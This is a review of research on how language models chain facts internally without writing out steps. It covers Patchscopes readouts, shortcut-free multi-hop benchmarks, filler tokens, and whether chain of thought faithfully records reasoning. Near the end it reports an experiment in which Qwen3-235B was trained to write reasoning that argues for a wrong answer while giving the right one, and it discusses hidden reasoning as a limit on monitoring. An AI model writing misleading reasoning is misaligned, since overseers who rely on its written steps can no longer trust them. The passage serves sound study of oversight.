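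The model's activations were read with Patchscopes, which copies the vector from one position into a second prompt. This prompt lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends in "x". The copied vector replaces the one for "x", and the model continues the text with a name and description. Patchscopes can therefore reveal names that span several tokens, such as "John Lennon" or "Great Red Spot", which the logit lens and the J-lens can't.

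The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. The end of the description is the last token of "Imagine", and the last position is "is". Each cell shows how often the method found the concept and the average layer at which it first did.

| Concept and position | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, at the end of the description | 46%, layer 8.9 | 46%, layer 11.9 |
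| Bridge, at the last position | 37%, layer 14.3 | 25%, layer 15.3 |
| Right answer, at the last position | 74%, layer 13.5 | 40%, layer 17.2 |

When the model answered correctly, the bridge appeared at the end of the description several layers before the answer appeared at the last position. All six models showed this order. Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from the end of the description to the last position in seven neighbouring layers at a time. Using this test and two kinds of readout, they found signs that relevant information moved between the two positions, mostly in the middle layers, in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions.

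The second hop also seems to work differently from recall about a named subject. In the experiments by Geva and colleagues, attention updates produced the answer at the last position more often than MLP updates did. In all six models here, MLP updates produced it more often than attention updates on correctly answered questions. One explanation is that attention delivers the bridge and MLPs then look up the fact about it, but the two studies also used different models and questions.

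When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge became readable at layer 8.9 on average, and information left the description afterwards, at layer 10.2. On the wrongly answered questions, the bridge became readable about three layers later, at layer 11.9, and information seemed to leave the description too early, at layer 7.5. If attention collects information before the model has worked out "John Lennon", later layers have nothing to look up.

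The evidence for this explanation is uneven. The bridge appeared later for wrongly answered questions than for correctly answered ones in only four of the six models, and in one of those the difference was just 0.2 layers. The timing of the transfer is also not quite comparable between the two groups. For correctly answered questions, blocking attention counted only if it made the answer wrong. For the others, any change in the text counted, which is easier to achieve and could make the transfer look earlier.

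Biran and colleagues tested the explanation more directly with back-patching. They took the vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there. This gives the model extra layers to finish the computation and lets it use knowledge that only the earlier layers contain. Back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers for at least one pair of layers, depending on the model and position.

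Those figures count a case as a success if back-patching worked for any pair of a later and an earlier layer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. Some pairs might work only because patching disturbs the activation, so it would help to compare them with random changes of the same size. The successful pairs did follow a pattern, though. In LLaMA 2 13B, back-patching at the end of the description worked best with vectors from the lower layers, where the bridge usually appears, and never worked when the vector went into a high layer. This would be expected if the model needs enough remaining layers to complete the second hop.

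### When the answer comes before the bridge

The table for Llama 3 8B also has a result that doesn't fit a simple chain. When the model answered correctly, the answer appeared at the last position slightly before the bridge did, at layer 13.5 compared with 14.3. The model could still be chaining if it had already used the bridge at the earlier position. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that on longer questions, the answer can become readable even before the bridge appears at that earlier position.

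They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using two- to four-hop questions from the MQuAKE benchmark that the model answered correctly and for which it knew every individual fact. They compared when the final answer first became readable at the last position with when the first bridge became readable at the last token of the subject.

In Llama 3 8B, the bridge came before the answer on two-hop questions, as expected, with the bridge at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. On four-hop questions the order reversed, with the first bridge at layer 5.6 and the final answer at layer 4.2. The table shows how often this happened on individual questions, counting only those where both concepts were readable at some layer.

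| Hops | Questions counted | Final answer readable before the first bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% |

Even on two-hop questions, then, the average hides a large minority of cases that don't follow the expected order.

Liu and colleagues explain this by separating two ways of recalling facts. In one, successive layers build on each other's results, as in the usual account of a chain. In the other, the last position, which has access to the whole question, activates likely answers directly from the wording. They describe the probability of the right answer as a mixture of these routes. In simplified notation, for a question with $n$ hops, it is

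$$P(\text{answer}) \approx w_{\text{chain}}\; q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n \;+\; w_{\text{direct}}\; d \;+\; \dots$$

Here $w_{\text{chain}}$ and $w_{\text{direct}}$ are the weights of the two routes, $q_i$ is the probability that hop $i$ succeeds given that all earlier hops succeeded, and $d$ is the probability that direct recall succeeds. The dots stand for less important routes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chain and direct recall each have a weight of 0.5, every hop succeeds with probability 0.9, and direct recall succeeds with probability 0.7. For two hops, the chain contributes $0.5 \times 0.9^2 \approx 0.41$ and direct recall contributes 0.35. For four hops, the chain's contribution falls to $0.5 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.33$, less than direct recall's 0.35. Longer questions might therefore rely more on direct recall, provided direct recall doesn't become harder at the same rate.

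The formula also fits the Dallas graph, which has both a two-step route and a shortcut. But the formula can fit almost any pattern of results unless researchers measure the weights. Liu and colleagues call their interpretation of the early answers hypothesis-driven.

The readouts are also noisy. In early layers, Patchscopes can produce random text that happens to contain a common name, such as a country or a city. Liu and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which the right name appeared, so each layer they checked was another chance for a lucky match. They tried to correct for this by discarding text that had little similarity to the question. When they applied the stricter of two such filters to the whole dataset, the final answer on four-hop questions still appeared first in Llama 3 8B, but only narrowly, at layer 5.8 compared with 5.9.

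Liu and colleagues tested whether the model uses the early answers by adding noise to the subject's input vector and recording the resulting activations. They then inserted these activations one at a time into a run without the noise. In GPT-J, disturbing the last few positions in early layers lowered the probability of the right answer more than disturbing the subject's position did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the last positions mattered much less than the subject's position.

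The two kinds of evidence are hard to combine. Llama 3 8B showed the clearest reversal in the readouts, but its early activations at the last positions had little effect. GPT-J depended more on those activations, but on four-hop questions its final answer appeared at layer 9.5 on average, well after the first bridge at layer 5.4. These averages come from few cases, because GPT-J answered only 42 of the four-hop questions correctly.

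The studies also selected different questions. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without the full description, so answers to the rest are more likely to involve a chain. Liu and colleagues required the model to know every fact, but a model can know them all and still use a shortcut. This difference could explain some of the disagreement.

Liu and colleagues show that the order of concepts in a readout is a poor guide to how a model answers longer questions, but their results don't rule out that the model also works through the bridges and relies on them for its final answer. Swapping the first bridge in Llama 3 8B on four-hop questions would test this. If the final answer changes to match the new bridge even when the original answer was readable first, the model relied on the chain, and the early answer had little influence. If the final answer stays the same,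 direct recall becomes the more likely explanation, provided the same swap does change the answers to shorter questions about the same bridge.

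## How many steps a model can chain without writing them down

The simplest way to measure latent reasoning is to ask a model a question with several hops, require an immediate answer, and count how often it is right. Researchers usually count only questions for which the model knows each fact separately, since a wrong answer could otherwise mean that it never learned one of them. The model may still have reached a right answer through a shortcut, such as a direct link from "largest planet" to "Great Red Spot", so the number of hops that models seem able to chain depends heavily on how well a test rules out shortcuts.

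### Measuring each hop

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for the two hops separately. They tested three sizes of LLaMA-2 on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. For the first hop, they compared this prompt with one that described someone else, such as the singer of "Thriller". The logit lens showed the bridge entity's name more strongly for the right description about 70% of the time. For the second hop, they strengthened the name inside the model and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", which happened in 60% of cases.

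The models passed both tests about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance (50% on each test). That is close to the 42% (0.7 × 0.6) expected if passing one test had no bearing on passing the other, so the average is weak evidence of a connected chain. Results varied widely by question type. For up to 23% of the types, the models passed both tests on more than 80% of prompts. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

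### Ruling out shortcuts

These tests measured activity inside the model, not whether its answers were correct. A follow-up, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024), scored the answers. One prompt asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, and ends in "the country of" for the model to complete. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But a model could also answer correctly without using the year, because Johansson's name often appears near "United States" or because "United States" is a likely way to continue "the country of".

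To exclude the first kind of shortcut, the researchers searched about 4.8 billion documents and dropped every question whose starting entity and answer appeared in the same one. To exclude the second, they followed Biran and colleagues and dropped questions that the model still got right with the starting entity deleted. They also discarded answers in which the model wrote down the bridge or listed several candidates. The score for the remaining questions is

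$$\text{latent composability} = \frac{\text{two-hop questions answered correctly}}{\text{two-hop questions for which the model knows both facts}}$$

GPT-4o scored 7.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 8.4%, the best of 41 models. On a similar set of questions without these precautions, scores were about three times as high.

The low averages depend on the mix of questions. GPT-4o scored 84.5% when the bridge was a country but only 5.7% when it was a year. Of the 7,232 questions in the dataset, 6,975 had a year as the bridge and only 166 had a country, so the overall score almost entirely reflects the year questions. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because they more often see facts about a country together, or already combined, during training. Planets are few and well known, so Jupiter may be more like a country than a year in this respect, but the dataset has no planets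 to test this.

The document search is only an approximation, because most companies don't publish their training data. The researchers could check the real training text for OLMo 7B, an open model. It answered 13 of 110 suitable questions correctly at some point in training, although it had never seen the starting entity and the answer together. In 12 of these cases, it had learned the two separate facts first. The researchers checked 557 saved versions of the model, so a few of these successes could be luck.

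### Facts invented for the test

Using invented facts excludes shortcuts more reliably. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on these facts, with 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", to let the models practise combining facts. The researchers held back the two-hop questions for the other 243 pairs as the test.

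The models learned the individual facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance on the test questions. The two models whose internal probabilities the researchers could check assigned the right city no higher probability than a city from another question chosen at random.

Finding the bridge too late, after the layers that store the second fact, doesn't seem to fully explain why the model fails to combine the facts. If facts were stored at random depths, they would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy should have been around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the order in Llama 3 8B by training layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and layers 12 to 24 on the second. In a separate experiment, they trained an intermediate layer to represent the bridge at the end of its description. Neither change made the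 model combine the facts.

The models did succeed when only one of the two facts was invented. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language. No document from its original training links this Kevin to Python's creator, so this is good evidence that the model combined two facts. The models also succeeded with two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

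The complete failure on separate invented facts is therefore weak evidence about what models can do with ordinary knowledge. Ordinary facts appear in training data in many different contexts, whereas fine-tuning presented each invented fact in a few fixed forms.

### Why knowing both facts may not be enough

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this pattern. The researchers trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on artificial facts that link one symbol to another. Every fact appeared on its own in training, but only some also appeared in two-hop questions. The researchers then tested the model on new combinations of facts.

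| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Also seen in two-hop questions | Also seen in two-hop questions | Eventually perfect |
| Seen only on its own | Also seen in two-hop questions | Improves later in training |
| Also seen in two-hop questions | Seen only on its own | Stays near chance |
| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | Stays near chance |

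Whether the model could learn to answer depended only on the second fact. This seems to be because the upper layers do different work in single-fact and two-hop questions. When the model recalls a single fact, the lower layers find the answer by about layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge, and the upper layers have to look up a fact about it. They never learn to do this for a fact that the model has seen only in isolation.

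Two further experiments support this account. A linear map from layer 5 predicted the final layer almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions, so the upper layers do more computation for two-hop questions. The researchers then trained the upper layers further on the isolated facts, using intermediate activations as input instead of words. This training included no two-hop questions, but it substantially improved accuracy on the combinations that had failed.

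This may also explain the results with invented facts. Balesni and colleagues' test questions combined two facts that the models had seen only separately, which is the case in the bottom row of the table. In the example about Kevin, the second fact is who created Python, which the model may have had plenty of practice using in other contexts. The comparison is tentative, because a small network trained on symbols may not behave like GPT-4o.

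The researchers prefer to fix this with a looped model, which runs its activations through the same layers twice. On the second pass, the model can look up a fact about the bridge with the same layers it would use for a name in the prompt. A looped version of their network could answer all four kinds of question.

### Results on newer models

Newer models do much better than the GPT-4o generation. A January 2026 test asked questions that chain ordinary facts that rarely appear together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions, and Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's figures are a little uncertain because users can't switch off its reasoning, and the workaround may have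 allowed some hidden reasoning.

OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra seems to chain more steps. For *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without ...*, Subramani (2026) wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The prompts told the models to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning. One series asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A certain city's airport is named after the inventor, and each version of the prompt identified the city less directly than the last.

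| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Guessing can't explain why Astra's accuracy dropped as the chain became longer. Few airports bear an inventor's name, so a model might guess the inventor without working out the city. But all four versions have the same answer, so this guess would work equally well for each.

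Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops, compared with two or three for Sol. The test was informal and used Subramani's own prompts, and the hop counts may be off by one. Subramani suspects that Astra benefits from a looped design, which would give it another chance to use facts stored in early layers. That agrees with Zhang and colleagues' results, but Astra and Sol may differ in many other ways, and Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence.

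Open models do worse on long chains of remembered facts. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, and reports the main results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models. These models knew every fact, but they answered only 37% to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. The researchers removed chains in which Wikidata directly links two entities that aren't neighbours in the chain. They didn't check whether the entities appeared together in text, so some two-hop successes could still come from shortcuts.

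The models did much better when the facts were in the prompt, even though the researchers replaced all the names with invented ones and added 16 similar chains as decoys. Every model answered 100% of the two-hop questions correctly. This is probably because attention can find a fact in the prompt from many layers, whereas the weights that store a remembered fact may be in only a few.

Kimi's accuracy still fell as chains got longer, from 99% with three hops to 81% with four, 58% with five and 29% with six. Each added hop cut accuracy by a larger proportion, about 18%, then 28%, then 50%. If every added hop were equally likely to fail, the proportion would stay the same. The growing drops would be expected if the model were running out of layers, though longer chains could also be harder for other reasons.

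The number of steps also depends on training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and named three more people, each born in the same year as someone in the first group. The models had to give the birth year of one person in the second group, and none reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Two-hop reasoning over text in the prompt is therefore an ability that models learn in training, and these models had barely begun to learn it.

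### What filler tokens add

Filler tokens, which have no relevant content, raised the January figures for Gemini and Opus 4. In this case, they were the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 60% to 46% on two hops and from 34% to 18% on three.

Filler tokens, such as dots, give an ordinary transformer more positions to compute at, but no more layers. A result from a late layer at one dot is available only to even later layers at the dots that follow. Filler should therefore help mainly with work that can be split across positions, such as recalling two facts in parallel. It should do less to lengthen a chain in which each step depends on the one before.

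In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) examined what happens at these positions in two large open models. The table shows accuracy without filler and with the best filler they report for each task.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a remembered one, such as the age at which Mozart died | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Add two remembered numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
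| Give a letter from an unstated name, such as the last letter of a state capital | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations stated in the prompt | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help.

The logit lens showed the intermediate results at the filler positions. When DeepSeek V3 added two remembered numbers, the first number appeared at the earliest dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so it had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

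To test whether the model uses this information, Brauer and colleagues took two questions that differed only in the remembered fact and replaced the keys and values at the filler positions in one run with those from the other. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the ranking and became the model's output 13% of the time. The filler positions influence the answer, but the model usually has enough information elsewhere that replacing them doesn't switch its output to the other answer.

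They also tried to recover the intermediate results without knowing what to look for. They collected the 50 words that the logit lens showed most strongly across the filler positions, relative to other questions, and asked another language model to guess what the first model had been computing. Its top two guesses contained the right intermediate results in 82% to 94% of cases. The second model partly inferred these results from context. For the sum of two atomic numbers in DeepSeek V3, the success rate dropped from 82% to 36% when the researchers left only numbers in the list, because the words they removed often included the names of the elements. The figures also cover only questions that the model answered correctly, on tasks whose steps are easy to name.

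Filler also helps some other models, but not all of the gain comes from extra reasoning. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 46% to 57% on multi-step arithmetic and from 72% to 82% on four-digit multiplication, while several others gained little or nothing. In one experiment with Qwen3-235B, filler helped even when the researchers stopped the filler positions from attending to the question. The model couldn't have used those positions to work on the question, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention.

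### Written steps as a record of reasoning

Each step in a written chain of thought becomes part of the text, unlike filler, which adds positions but no readable content. So once a model has written "The largest planet is Jupiter", only one hop is left. In Yang and colleagues' shortcut-free test, doing so raised GPT-4o's score from 7.6% to 92.8%. Writing out the steps also made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less dependent on its internal concepts in the ablation experiment on school mathematics.

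Brauer and colleagues also found that with filler dots, the steps of the equation task were spread over the dots in the same order of depth as when the model answered immediately. With written reasoning, each intermediate result appeared just before the position where the model wrote it down.

Written reasoning is most informative when a problem needs more steps than the model can take internally. If a model fails a six-hop question without writing but solves it with written steps, it probably relied on what it wrote. If it can answer a two-hop question immediately, the steps it writes may explain an answer it had already found. Baherwani and colleagues cite work in which researchers decoded a model's final answer from its activations well before the written reasoning revealed it.

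One way to check whether the model uses a written step is to change "Jupiter" to "Neptune" in its reasoning and let it continue. If it still answers "Great Red Spot", the written step had little influence. If it answers "Great Dark Spot", it uses the written step but may not have needed to, since it could have reached the original answer without writing the step down.

If a step is missing from what a model writes, that is also weak evidence that the model skipped it. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 had to multiply two numbers but reply "N/A" if the product was odd. Filler raised the rate of correct "N/A" replies from 33.5% to 44.5% without lowering accuracy on the other problems. Nothing in the filler showed that the model was checking whether the product was odd. Filler made no significant difference for more complicated conditions, such as whether the product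 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning argue for a different answer than the one it gives. Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-235B for answering correctly while its written reasoning misled another model. Qwen learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait", and argue for a wrong answer before giving the right one at the end. Because the reward was designed to produce misleading text, this doesn't show that ordinary training has the same effect.

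How well written reasoning can serve as a record also depends on a model's design. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to estimate how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without putting it into words, and argues that AI companies should disclose how much of this reasoning their designs allow. Subramani's comparison suggests that such an estimate may not be enough by itself. Subramani estimates that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, yet Astra can answer questions with several more hops.
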